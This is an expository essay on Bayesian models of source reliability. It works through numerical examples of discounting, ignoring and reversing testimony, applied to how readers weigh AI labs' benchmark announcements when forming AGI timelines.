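# When distrust of a source reverses a Bayesian update: credibility models and AI labs' benchmark announcements

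## How a report changes a belief

Bayesian models of testimony describe how a person should revise a belief after hearing a report from a source that may be mistaken or dishonest. Philosophers and psychologists developed these models with witnesses, doctors and scientific experts in mind, but they apply equally to a company that describes its own product. AI labs usually do this through benchmark announcements, which are public statements of a new AI model's score on a standard test.

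Many people read these announcements for what they imply about artificial general intelligence (AGI). A person's AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI matches people at most intellectual work. Forecasters often quote only the median, the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2029 in early 2022 to 2027 by December of that year.

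Suppose a lab announces a record score. One reader shortens her AGI timeline, moving probability toward earlier dates. Another, who has a low opinion of AI labs, lengthens his because he thinks a lab close to AGI would not need to publicize a test so heavily. Can both be reasoning well from the same announcement?

Skeptical readers of this kind have evidence for their distrust. In 2026, OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra as the start of an "AGI era", which specialists disputed in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Astra's score on one test, ARC-AGI-3, depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with the one built by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test. A reader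 who knows this might give the higher figure less weight, ignore it, or even count it as a sign that AGI is further off, and each response needs a different justification.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

A person's probability for a hypothesis before the evidence arrives is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

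$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the posterior odds and the last fraction is the prior odds. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. When the evidence is somebody's report, the likelihood ratio is P(report | H) divided by P(report | not H).

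Henderson and Gebharter use a medical test as an example in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. The test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the patient has the disease and 0.3 if not, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. If a doctor's prior for the disease is 0.2, a positive result raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.67, which is a probability of 0.4. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 such patients, 20 have the disease, and 16 of them test positive. Of the 80 without the disease, 24 test positive. So 16 of the 40 positive results, or 0.4, come from patients with the disease.

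A colleague who starts at 0.8 and sees the same result goes up to about 0.91. The two doctors move by different amounts, but they move the same way, and a little algebra shows why. Write *p* for the prior, *a* for P(E | H) and *b* for P(E | not H). Then

$$\text{posterior} - \text{prior} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Unless the doctor was already certain, everything on the right except (*a* − *b*) is positive. So belief in H rises if *a* is larger than *b*, falls if *a* is smaller, and stays put if they are equal. In terms of the ratio, as Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, put it, values above 1 raise belief in H, values below 1 lower it, and a value of exactly 1 leaves it alone. The prior affects only the size of the change. (Henderson and Gebharter print the ratio the other way up, with "not H" on top, so in their formulas a value above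 1 lowers belief.)

A report can therefore be very probable if H is true and still count against H, as long as it is even more probable if H is false.

### Discounting, ignoring and reversing

A listener who distrusts a speaker can respond to a report in three ways. Discounting means moving in the direction of the report, but less than a trusting listener with the same prior would. Ignoring means not moving at all. Reversal means lowering one's belief in a hypothesis H on hearing a report that H is true, or that something normally taken to support H is true. The definition includes supporting evidence because labs' benchmark announcements report a score, and the reader has to infer from it whether the lab has AGI or is close to it.

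O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, built a model in which all three responses come from one formula. Their simulated scientists share results with one another, and each trusts a colleague less the further apart their opinions are. Suppose Ian tells Jill about some evidence E. Jill settles on a probability *q* that E really happened, and then averages over the two possibilities:

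$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q \cdot P(H \mid E) + (1-q) \cdot P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

O'Connor and Weatherall set *q* equal to 1 − *dm*(1 − P(E)), or to zero if that is negative. Here *d* is the distance between Ian's and Jill's probabilities for H, and *m* sets how fast trust falls as *d* grows.

To illustrate with the medical test, suppose Jill is the doctor with the prior of 0.2, Ian tells her that the patient tested positive, and *m* is 2. Before Ian speaks, Jill expects a positive result with probability 0.4. The second-to-last column gives the likelihood ratio that would have produced the same change by Bayes' rule.

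| Ian's probability for the disease | Jill's *q* (the test really was positive) | Jill's new probability for the disease | Equivalent likelihood ratio | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 2.67 | Full trust |
| 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.71 | Discounting |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Ignoring |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.44 | Reversal |

The last row, which O'Connor and Weatherall call "anti-updating", is much stranger than the two above it. Jill thought a positive result fairly likely, and she now thinks it very unlikely, purely because Ian told her it happened. O'Connor and Weatherall note that their formula can be used to work out which beliefs about Ian would justify each response. In this row, Jill must think Ian is six times as likely to announce a positive result after a negative test as after a positive one. Ian's confidence about the diagnosis alone hardly supports that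 belief. O'Connor and Weatherall describe the formula as arbitrary and do not claim that the rule behind it is rational for an individual. The model helps distinguish the responses, but it can't be used to determine when each is justified.

People can stay divided permanently just by ignoring each other. In the version of the model where scientists may ignore each other's results but never update against them, about half of the simulation runs ended in a permanent split, though O'Connor and Weatherall warn that the share depends on the settings they chose. A long-running disagreement between optimists and skeptics about AGI is therefore no evidence that anyone is updating in reverse.

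People readily discount reports from sources they distrust. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, gave 97 school students short dialogues in which one character argues, for example, that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. The character had read about either one or fifty experiments, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the other character should be. Ratings were higher for fifty experiments than for one, and higher for *Science* than for the email, and the extra experiments raised ratings more when the source was good. This is the pattern Bayes' rule predicts. However, the scale ran from "unconvinced" to "very convinced", so students could not record a view that the email made the drug look *less* safe.

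### "They would say that anyway"

The most common complaint about a source with a stake in the matter is that it would have said the same thing whatever the facts. Mandy Rice-Davies famously made this complaint in a London court in 1963. When a lawyer told her that Lord Astor had denied having an affair with her, she answered, "Well he would, wouldn't he?"

The retort is correct as a matter of probability. If Astor was sure to deny the affair whether or not it took place, then P(denial | affair) and P(denial | no affair) are equal, their ratio is 1, and the denial is not evidence for or against the affair. Someone who thought an affair 60% likely before the denial should still think it 60% likely afterwards. Raising that to 80% because of the denial requires a further premise, such as that innocent men are less likely than guilty ones to deny an accusation.

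Likewise, if a skeptical reader thinks labs announce a record whenever they can, however far off AGI is, the lab's announcement should leave his timeline unchanged. He should lengthen it only if he thinks the lab was *more* likely to make this announcement if AGI is far away than if it is near.

In practice, what a source reports usually depends at least slightly on the truth. Suppose a reader thinks that a lab would announce a record this year with probability 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.90 if it is far. An announcement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and barely changes his belief. Silence would have a ratio of 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, and would halve his odds that AGI is near. People who expect regular good news from a source therefore learn little from each item and much more if the news stops.

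A randomizing source is equally likely to give a positive report whether the claim is true or false, so its report gives a listener no reason to change their belief. It is easy to confuse with a liar, but Hahn and colleagues point out that when a listener takes someone for a liar, the opposite of the statement becomes more probable. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of a measuring instrument whose scale is reversed, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. An owner who knows about the fault can still use it to find out the temperature.

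### Honesty and competence

Reliability, meaning how strongly a source's reports depend on the truth, is determined jointly by competence (believing what is true) and honesty (saying what one believes), which vary independently. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) calls these expertise and trustworthiness, and illustrates them with a carpenter. She knows a great deal about wood, but if she has surplus stock to sell, she may recommend it for a job it doesn't suit.

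An invented example shows how a source's accuracy and honesty combine. A customer asks a carpenter whether a certain wood will last outdoors. The carpenter judges such questions correctly nine times in ten, so if she is honest, her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. But suppose the customer thinks there is an even chance that she is clearing stock and would say yes regardless. Averaged over the two cases, the probability of a "yes" is 0.95 if the wood will last and 0.55 if it won't, so the ratio drops to about 1.7. An honest apprentice who is right only six times in ten has a ratio of 1.5. If the customer suspects the apprentice as much as the carpenter, that ratio falls to 1.14, and a "yes" should barely change the customer's belief. Hahn and colleagues show that whatever a listener believes about the source and the message, averaging in this way combines those beliefs into a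 single likelihood ratio.

*Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility* (Hu and Ho, 2024) models how a listener works out whether a source lacks expertise or good intentions. The listener judges both using shared knowledge of familiar topics, then applies that judgment to new ones. Readers of AI labs' claims can do something similar, but they have to consider what each claim is about. A lab is well placed to know how its own model scored, so doubts about an announced score are mostly doubts about honesty, for instance about which setup the lab chose to publicize. When a lab gives its opinion on when AGI will arrive, however, a reader can believe it is completely honest and still doubt its competence.

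### When two people must move the same way

A Bayesian network can represent what a person believes about how a report comes about. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means, roughly, that the first directly influences the second. Each variable with incoming arrows has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A variable with no incoming arrows is a root node and needs its own prior.

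The smallest useful network has two variables and one arrow, from the hypothesis H to the evidence E, so H is the only root node. For the medical test, H is the disease and E is the result. The table for E contains 0.8 and 0.3.

Two people who accept this network and the same table, and disagree only about the prior, cannot move in opposite directions on the same evidence, which is called contrary updating. Jern, Chang and Kemp give a short proof in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, which predates their 2014 paper, and credit the observation to Lopes. Contrary updating requires one person's change in belief to be positive and the other's negative, so the product of the two changes must be negative. By the formula above, each change has the same sign as (*a* − *b*). The two people share *a* and *b*, so the product has the sign of (*a* − *b*)², which is never negative.

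The result rules out both kinds of contrary updating in the two-variable network. A single piece of evidence cannot move two people's beliefs away from each other, which is belief polarization, or toward each other. Many psychologists had assumed that sensible people with opposed views should move closer together when they see the same evidence, and that only polarization needed explaining.

People can easily update in opposite directions when they disagree about the table itself. In an example from the 2014 paper by Jern and colleagues, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob believes that Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger. Both reason soundly, but one of them is wrong about who is playing white. If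 they add that fact to the network as a third variable, they can share a table and differ only in their priors about who is playing white.

*Polarization and Disagreement* (Henderson, 2026) explains that two people who start with the same view of a hypothesis, and differ only in how far they trust their sources, can end up further apart after seeing the same evidence. If both readers of the benchmark announcement are reasoning well, their opposite reactions come from disagreeing about how probable the announcement was on each view of AGI, not from one of them having expected AGI sooner to begin with. An obvious source of that disagreement is what each of them thinks of the lab.

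## When distrust only weakens a report: the Bovens–Hartmann model

A Bayesian network can include a reader's opinion of a lab as a separate variable. The network then has two root nodes, the hypothesis H and the reliability of the source, each with an arrow to the report. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian epistemology*, give one of the two most prominent models of this kind. They had already applied it to faulty scientific instruments in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (2002). In their model, a single report that H is true slightly raises a listener's belief in H even if she distrusts the source almost completely.

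### Truth-teller or randomizer

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either reliable, and always reports the truth about H, or an unreliable randomizer, whose reports do not depend on H. The listener assigns probability *r* to the source being reliable and prior probability *h* to H. A randomizer gives a positive report with probability *a* (not the *a* in the earlier formula). The model also makes reliability independent of H, so before any report arrives, learning that the source is reliable would not change the listener's belief in H.

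Merdes and colleagues defend the randomizer as a way of representing ignorance. A listener usually knows little about how an unreliable source arrives at its statements, so she treats them as unconnected with the truth. She need not believe that a company actually writes its press releases at random. Biedermann, in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, uses the same model for forensic evidence, where a court may have to weigh an examiner's report without good data on how often such examiners make mistakes.

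If H is true, a positive report can come about in two ways. Either the source is reliable, which has probability *r*, or it is a randomizer that happens to say yes, which has probability (1 − *r*)*a*. If H is false, only a randomizer can produce the report. So the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid H)}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{r + (1-r)a}{(1-r)a} = 1 + \frac{r}{a(1-r)}$$

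Nothing in the last fraction can be negative, so the ratio never falls below 1. It equals 1 only if *r* is zero, which means the listener is certain that the source is a randomizer. The ratio grows without limit as *r* approaches 1.

Suppose a lab says that AGI is near, and a reader had given that a probability of 0.2. He sets *a* at 0.5 and gives the lab a one-in-five chance of being reliable. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and his belief rises to 0.27. If he gives the lab only a one-in-fifty chance of being reliable, the ratio is 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, and his belief rises only to 0.206. He might well describe that as ignoring the lab.

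| Trust in the lab before (*r*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that AGI is near, after | Trust in the lab, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.206 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The value of *a* is the reader's estimate of how likely an unreliable lab is to give good news. If he thinks such a lab would always say that AGI is near, as in the complaint "they would say that anyway", *a* is 1. With *r* at 0.2, the ratio is still 1.25, because he has left some chance that this lab would have told the truth. The statement is worthless to him only if *r* is also zero.

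Eagerness matters more for bad news. If *a* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.2, a statement that AGI is near has a ratio of about 1.28 and raises the reader's odds by roughly a quarter. If the lab instead says that AGI is *not* near, the ratio is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, and the odds fall by more than two-thirds. An unreliable lab would rarely say this, so the statement probably comes from a reliable one.

### The report also changes trust in the source

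The last column of the table shows that the statement lowers the reader's trust in the lab. The reason is easier to see if we count cases in 100 occasions like the one in the example, with a prior of 0.2, trust of 0.2 and *a* at 0.5.

| | Occasions | Positive reports |
|---|---|---|
| H true, source reliable | 4 | 4 |
| H true, source a randomizer | 16 | 8 |
| H false, source reliable | 16 | 0 |
| H false, source a randomizer | 64 | 32 |
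| Total | 100 | 44 |

H is true in 12 of the 44 cases with a positive report, or 0.27. The source is reliable in only 4 of them, or 0.09, because a reliable source says yes exactly when H is true, which the reader thought unlikely, whereas a randomizer says yes half the time. A reliable source gives a positive report with probability *h*, the prior probability of H, and a randomizer does so with probability *a*, so a positive report multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by *h*/*a*. Trust in the source therefore falls when *h* is less than *a* and rises when it is greater.

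It may seem odd that the reader trusts the lab less because of what it said and yet believes what it said more than before. But consider what he should think in each case. If the lab is reliable, H is certainly true. If the lab is a randomizer, its statement carries no information and H keeps its prior. Write *r′* for his trust after the report. His new belief in H is the average of the two cases:

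$$P(H \mid \text{report}) = r' \cdot 1 + (1-r')\,h = h + r'(1-h)$$

In the example this is 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8, or about 0.27. Belief in H cannot fall below the prior, however little the reader trusts the source, because at worst he learns nothing from the report.

An optimist who starts with the same trust of 0.2 but thinks AGI 80% likely to be near raises her belief in H to 0.86 and her trust in the lab to 0.29. She and the skeptic began with the same opinion of the lab and now disagree about it, although both moved toward H. Henderson and Gebharter point out that people can polarize about a source in this way without polarizing about the hypothesis. Because the optimist now trusts the lab more than the skeptic does, a later claim from the lab about an unrelated subject will have a ratio of 1.8 for her and 1.2 for the skeptic, with *a* still at 0.5.

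People do seem to judge sources by what they say. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants revised their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was. Participants also gave a claim more weight when its source seemed more reliable.

The formulas for a single report cannot simply be applied again when the same source makes a second one. Suppose the source in the example reports H twice, and that a randomizer tosses a new coin for each report. Of the 100 occasions, all 4 with a reliable source and a true H produce two positive reports. So do 4 of the 16 with a randomizer and a true H, and 16 of the 64 with a randomizer and a false H. Belief in H should therefore be 8/24, or 0.33, and trust should be 4/24, or 0.17. Applying the formulas again to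 the figures of 0.27 and 0.09 gives 0.31 and 0.05 instead, so trust falls when it should rise. Merdes and colleagues explain that H and reliability are independent only until the first report. After that, H is true in every case where the source is reliable, and separate probabilities for H and reliability do not capture this dependence.

Of course, a lab that repeats a press release has not tossed a fresh coin, and hearing it twice adds nothing.

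In this model, a reliable source never makes a mistake, so a source that reports both H and its opposite even once must be a randomizer. Trust in it drops to zero, and belief in H returns exactly to the prior. Real sources make occasional errors without being worthless, so the model works better for a few reports than for a long record.

### A second record can lower belief

In the example, the lab says outright that AGI is near, but a benchmark announcement is less direct. Merdes and colleagues compare a doctor who tells a patient he has a disease with one who tells the patient his blood test shows a marker for it. Bovens and Hartmann model indirect reports by placing another variable, which they call a test consequence, between H and the report. They require only that the test consequence be more probable if H is true than if H is false. A single positive report about it still raises belief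 in H, though by less than a direct report would.

Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive report can then lower belief in H if it comes from the same source and concerns a *different* test consequence.

For example, a reader thinks AGI is near with probability 0.2. She thinks a record on any given benchmark this year has probability 0.4 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is far, and that records on different benchmarks are independent given whether AGI is near. She also thinks the lab is reliable with probability 0.5, and that an unreliable lab would announce a record on any given benchmark with probability 0.9. The lab then announces a record. This announcement has probability 0.65 if AGI is near and 0.50 if it is far, a ratio of 1.3, so her probability that AGI is near rises to 0.245. Then the lab announces a record on another benchmark. The two announcements together have probability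 0.485 if AGI is near and 0.41 if it is far, a ratio of about 1.18, so her probability falls to 0.228.

The drop comes from her falling trust in the lab, which went from 0.5 to 0.15 after one announcement and to 0.05 after two, because two records in a row are much more typical of a lab that announces records regardless of its results. The second announcement adds some support for H, but it also makes her give the first much less credit. Bovens and Hartmann find the effect most widespread when initial trust is low, randomizers nearly always say yes, and the test consequence is improbable even if H is true.

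This is a full reversal, and it requires only a source that might be a randomizer, not a dishonest one. But two or more record announcements, taken together, are always more probable if AGI is near than if it is far, whether or not she trusts the lab, so their combined ratio is above 1. A later announcement can therefore undo some of the increase from earlier ones, but it can't leave her thinking AGI is less likely to be near than she did before the lab said anything.

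### When two sources disagree

A single report that H is true has a likelihood ratio of at least 1, whatever the listener's prior and trust in the source. Henderson and Gebharter conclude that one report cannot polarize two people about H in this model, but they show that two conflicting reports can.

Their paper opens with a murder trial. The police tell two jurors, Alice and Bob, that a weapon like the one used was in the defendant's house, and forensic scientists tell them that the DNA on the body is not the defendant's. The numerical example later in the paper fits this story. Alice starts out fairly sure of guilt and trusts the police more than the scientists, while Bob starts out doubtful and trusts the scientists more. Both set *a* at 0.4.

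| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for guilt | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Trust in the police | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Trust in the forensic scientists | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of the police report | 4.75 | 2.67 |
| Likelihood ratio of the DNA report | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Combined ratio | 2.25 | 0.76 |
| Belief in guilt afterwards | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Alice and Bob have moved further apart after hearing the same evidence. Their priors for guilt did not cause this divergence. If they had exchanged priors but kept their opinions of the sources, they would have moved closer together, from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.43 and 0.70. If both had started at 0.5, they would still have moved apart, to 0.69 and 0.43.

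Neither juror reverses the direction of a report. Each report moves both jurors' beliefs the same way, and they differ only in how much. The police report on its own would raise Bob's belief in guilt from 0.25 to 0.47, and the DNA report on its own would lower Alice's from 0.75 to 0.59. Bob's belief in guilt falls over the trial, so an onlooker who knew only about the police report would wrongly conclude that he had taken it as evidence of innocence.

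The same mistake is easy to make about readers of AI news, because articles often report a lab's announcement alongside an outside evaluator's less flattering result. If a reader who trusts the evaluator more than the lab finishes such an article with a longer AGI timeline, the evaluator's result may have lengthened it, rather than the lab's announcement.

Which of two conflicting reports prevails depends on *a* as well as on trust. Under Henderson and Gebharter's condition, belief in H falls if the odds of reliability for the source that denies H exceed (1 − *a*)/*a* times the odds for the source that asserts it. When *a* is 0.5, the more trusted source prevails. When *a* is 0.9, the denial prevails even if its source has only a little over one-ninth of the other's odds, because randomizers then seldom deny H.

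Henderson and Gebharter also ask how common polarization could be. Suppose that belief in H falls for a fraction *x* of all possible combinations of trust in the two sources and rises for the rest. If Alice has the lower prior, she and Bob polarize when her combination lowers belief and his raises it. This happens for *x*(1 − *x*) of the possible pairs of combinations, which is at most a quarter, and reaches a quarter when *a* is 0.5. More reports cannot raise the share above a quarter, and it shrinks if the positive and negative reports are unequal in number. But this assumes that every level of trust is equally common. Polarization could be far more frequent in a population where people who expect AGI soon mostly trust labs and people who don't mostly trust the labs' critics.

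Unequal trust probably does not explain the best-known experiment on polarization. Lord and colleagues (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Henderson and Gebharter note that participants had no particular reason to trust one study more than the other before reading them. If trust in the two sources is equal, everyone in the model moves in the same direction. Readers of AI news have more reason to trust sources unequally, since they usually know who is speaking and already have an opinion of them.

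### Two assumptions behind the limit

It is usually safe to assume that reliability is independent of H. Merdes and colleagues use the example of an acquaintance who claims on social media that vaccines cause autism. Whether vaccines do so has no effect on the acquaintance's character. They give as an exception the hypothesis that people in general suffer from confirmation bias, which, if true, would make a human source less reliable.

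For a direct report about H, dropping the assumption that the source's reliability is independent of H cannot by itself reverse the update. If H is true, a reliable source always says yes and a randomizer says yes with probability *a*, so the chance of a positive report is at least *a*. If H is false, only a randomizer says yes, so the chance is at most *a*. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 1, however reliability and H are related.

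A report about a benchmark lacks this protection. Suppose a reader thinks the lab is reliable with probability 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it is far. A real record has probability 0.5 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it is far, and an unreliable lab announces one with probability 0.9. The announcement then has probability 0.58 if AGI is near and 0.80 if it is far, a ratio of about 0.73. The announcement looks like hype, which on these beliefs is much more likely if AGI is far off. The reader would need a reason to think that honesty and progress are so strongly correlated.

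The other assumption is that an unreliable source is uninformative, and for direct reports the limit depends entirely on it. An earlier paper, *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, builds this assumption into its definition of a partly reliable source, which is more reliable than a randomizer but less reliable than a truth-teller. The definition excludes systematic liars, so no amount of evidence can lead a listener to conclude that she has met one. Merdes and colleagues note that adding the liar as a third source type would be easy. They also see a practical reason to leave it out if liars are rare, since a listener who never considers them avoids mistaking honest sources for liars.

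That case is weaker for a listener who already has almost no trust in the source. With *r* at 0.02, the ratio of 1.04 depends on an unreliable lab being equally likely to say that AGI is near whether or not it is. If such a lab were just over two percentage points more likely to say so when AGI is far off, the ratio would fall below 1.

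## When distrust reverses a report: sources that are wrong more often than chance

A source that might be a randomizer gives a listener no reason to lower her belief in a direct claim, H. She has a reason only if she suspects that the source is anti-reliable, meaning that it is more likely to report H when H is false than when H is true. She need not be sure of this. She may think the source could be honest, careless or lying, and whether she should lower her belief depends on how she divides her probability among these types.

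Suppose the type is independent of H. Write *wᵢ* for the probability of type *i*, *tᵢ* for its chance of making the report if H is true, and *fᵢ* for its chance of making the report if H is false. Averaging over the types gives

$$P(\text{report} \mid H) - P(\text{report} \mid \text{not } H) = \sum_i w_i\,(t_i - f_i)$$

The report lowers belief in H exactly when this sum is negative. A truth-teller contributes +1 times its probability, and a randomizer contributes nothing. A shill that asserts H 90% of the time when it is false and 70% of the time when it is true contributes −0.2 times its probability. If the source must be one of these three types, the listener should lower her belief in H only if she thinks the shill is more than five times as likely as the truth-teller.

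The listener's prior for H does not appear in the sum, so a claim's absurdity alone cannot turn the report into evidence against it.

### Truth-tellers, randomizers and inverters

An inverter always reports the opposite of the truth, so it contributes −1 times its probability. Let *r* be the probability that the source is a truth-teller and *v* the probability that it is an inverter. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which says yes with probability *a*. The likelihood ratio of a yes is

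$$\frac{r + (1-r-v)\,a}{v + (1-r-v)\,a}$$

The ratio is below 1 exactly when *v* is greater than *r*. The randomizer adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which moves the ratio closer to 1 but never past it.

The readers in the table below all start with a 0.2 probability that AGI is near and think the source is three times as likely to be an inverter as a truth-teller. They differ in how likely they think it is to be a randomizer. The value of *a* is 0.5.

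| Truth-teller | Inverter | Randomizer | Likelihood ratio | Belief that AGI is near, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

A small reversal takes very little suspicion if the listener has almost no trust in the source, but a large one takes a lot even then. For a yes to halve the odds of H when *a* is 0.5, she must give the inverter a probability of at least a third, even if she has ruled out the truth-teller. When *a* is 0.9, that minimum rises to almost a half.

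When a question has only two possible answers, a source that is certainly an inverter is as useful as a truth-teller, like the instrument with the reversed scale. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, call such a source "anti-perfect" and class it with the perfect source. In an example from Collins and colleagues, a traveler who hears from a systematic liar that her destination lies to the left should turn right. With more possible answers, the liar's report is less useful. At a junction with four equally likely roads, "left" rules out one road and raises the probability of each of the others from 1/4 to 1/3. Similarly, if a known liar names 2028 as the year AGI will arrive, we can rule out 2028 but learn little about the other years.

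An implausible claim can also lead a reader to reverse the source's later claims. Suppose a reader thinks a lab is a truth-teller with probability 0.3, an inverter with probability 0.1 and otherwise a randomizer. The lab says that AGI is near, which he had thought 20% likely. In 100 such cases, truth-tellers would say this 6 times, inverters 8 times and randomizers 30 times. His belief that AGI is near rises to 12/44, or 0.27, but he now thinks the lab is more likely to be an inverter (8/44) than a truth-teller (6/44). If its next claim is about an unrelated subject, the likelihood ratio is about 0.91, so he should believe that claim less after hearing it. If the lab instead reports again that AGI is near, his belief rises to 0.31, because he has to judge both reports together using his initial trust in the lab.

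### A poor track record is not enough

A source can be usually wrong without being anti-reliable. Imagine a pundit who is asked whether various things will happen this year and answers yes 90% of the time, whatever the facts. If only 20% of those things happen, she is right 26% of the time. But she is a randomizer, so her yes has a likelihood ratio of 1. Haenni and Hartmann call the extreme case, a source that always says yes, a yes-man, and their examples include a shorted electrical circuit with a constant output.

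To test whether the pundit is anti-reliable, one would compare how often she said yes to things that happened with how often she said yes to things that didn't. This comparison is hard to make for AGI. If a forecaster has announced every year for a decade that AGI is imminent, and it has not come, his record shows that he is likely to say so when it is false, but includes no cases in which it was true. The record is therefore a reason to discount his next announcement, but not to treat it as evidence that AGI isn't imminent.

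### Olsson's model

A listener can consider every degree of reliability from 0 to 1 instead of a few source types. *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson 2013) describes a model of this kind, Laputa, which Olsson developed with Staffan Angere. Reliability is the probability that a source reports H if H is true, which the model assumes is equal to the probability that the source denies H if H is false. An inverter has reliability 0, a coin-tosser 0.5 and a truth-teller 1. The listener's trust is a probability distribution over the whole range from 0 to 1.

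For a single report that H is true, only the mean *m* of the distribution matters. The likelihood ratio is *m*/(1 − *m*). *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) derives the result that belief in H rises if *m* is above one half, falls if it is below, and stays the same if it equals one half. This agrees with the condition for the three types. When *a* is 0.5, their mean reliability is 0.5 + (*r* − *v*)/2, which is below one half exactly when *v* exceeds *r*.

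In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) gives an example with two listeners, Mary and John. Mary gives H a probability of 0.75, and John gives it 0.25. Mary's mean trust in a source is 0.54 and John's is 0.46, so she thinks it slightly more reliable than chance and he thinks it slightly less. When the source reports H, the likelihood ratio is 1.17 for Mary and 0.85 for John, so her belief rises to 0.78 and his falls to 0.22.

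The report also shifts the trust distribution. If *h* is the listener's prior for H and *s*² is the variance of the distribution, then

$$\text{new mean} - m = \frac{(2h-1)\,s^2}{hm + (1-h)(1-m)}$$

After a source reports H, the listener trusts it more if she already thought H more likely than not, and less if she thought H less likely than not. The change is proportional to the variance of her estimate of the source's reliability, so her trust hardly changes if she already has a settled opinion of the source.

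Vallinder and Olsson describe how this can cause a "spiral of distrust". In their simulations, people also update on their own investigations. Someone whose investigations are right 60% of the time may get a run of wrong results and conclude both that H is false and that her methods mislead her. When correct results then arrive, she takes them as further evidence against H. Overconfidence gives some protection. When investigations were right 60% of the time, raising people's trust in them from 0.6 to 0.7 increased the average gain in belief in the truth by 70%. At 80% accuracy, the same degree of overconfidence increased it by only 9%.

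The model assumes that a source is equally accurate whether H is true or false, so it fits eager sources poorly. The pundit asserts 90% of truths and denies only 10% of falsehoods, so no single reliability describes her. A listener who used her overall success rate of 0.26 as her mean reliability would give her "yes" a likelihood ratio of 0.35, when it should be 1. Vallinder and Olsson treat the assumption as a simplification that can be relaxed, and anyone applying the model to companies that mostly announce good news would have to relax it.

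### When the reversal comes from a shortcut

Merdes and colleagues point out that Laputa reapplies the single-report formulas after each report instead of calculating exactly from all the reports together, the same shortcut that goes wrong in Bovens and Hartmann's model. The choice between these methods can determine whether a listener reverses at all.

Suppose a skeptic has a prior of 0.2 for H and a trust distribution with density 2*ρ* and mean 2/3, where *ρ* is the source's reliability. Merdes and colleagues use the same distribution in their simulations. The source reports H *n* times, and its errors are independent given its reliability. In the exact calculation, these reports are *n* + 1 times as probable if H is true as if it is false.

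| Reports heard | Belief in H, with the shortcut | Mean trust, with the shortcut | Belief in H, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.583 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.520 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.481 | 0.497 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.492 | 0.67 |

With the shortcut, the skeptic's trust drops below one half after six reports, and the seventh lowers his belief. The exact calculation never reverses.

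The shortcut also explains another version of Olsson's example, in which John and Mary both have a mean trust of exactly one half. They ignore the first report and move apart on the second. Neither should ever move if the updates are calculated exactly, because their trust distributions are identical and symmetric about one half, which makes any number of reports of H equally probable whether H is true or false. But when their means are 0.46 and 0.54, they move apart on the first report, before the shortcut can have any effect.

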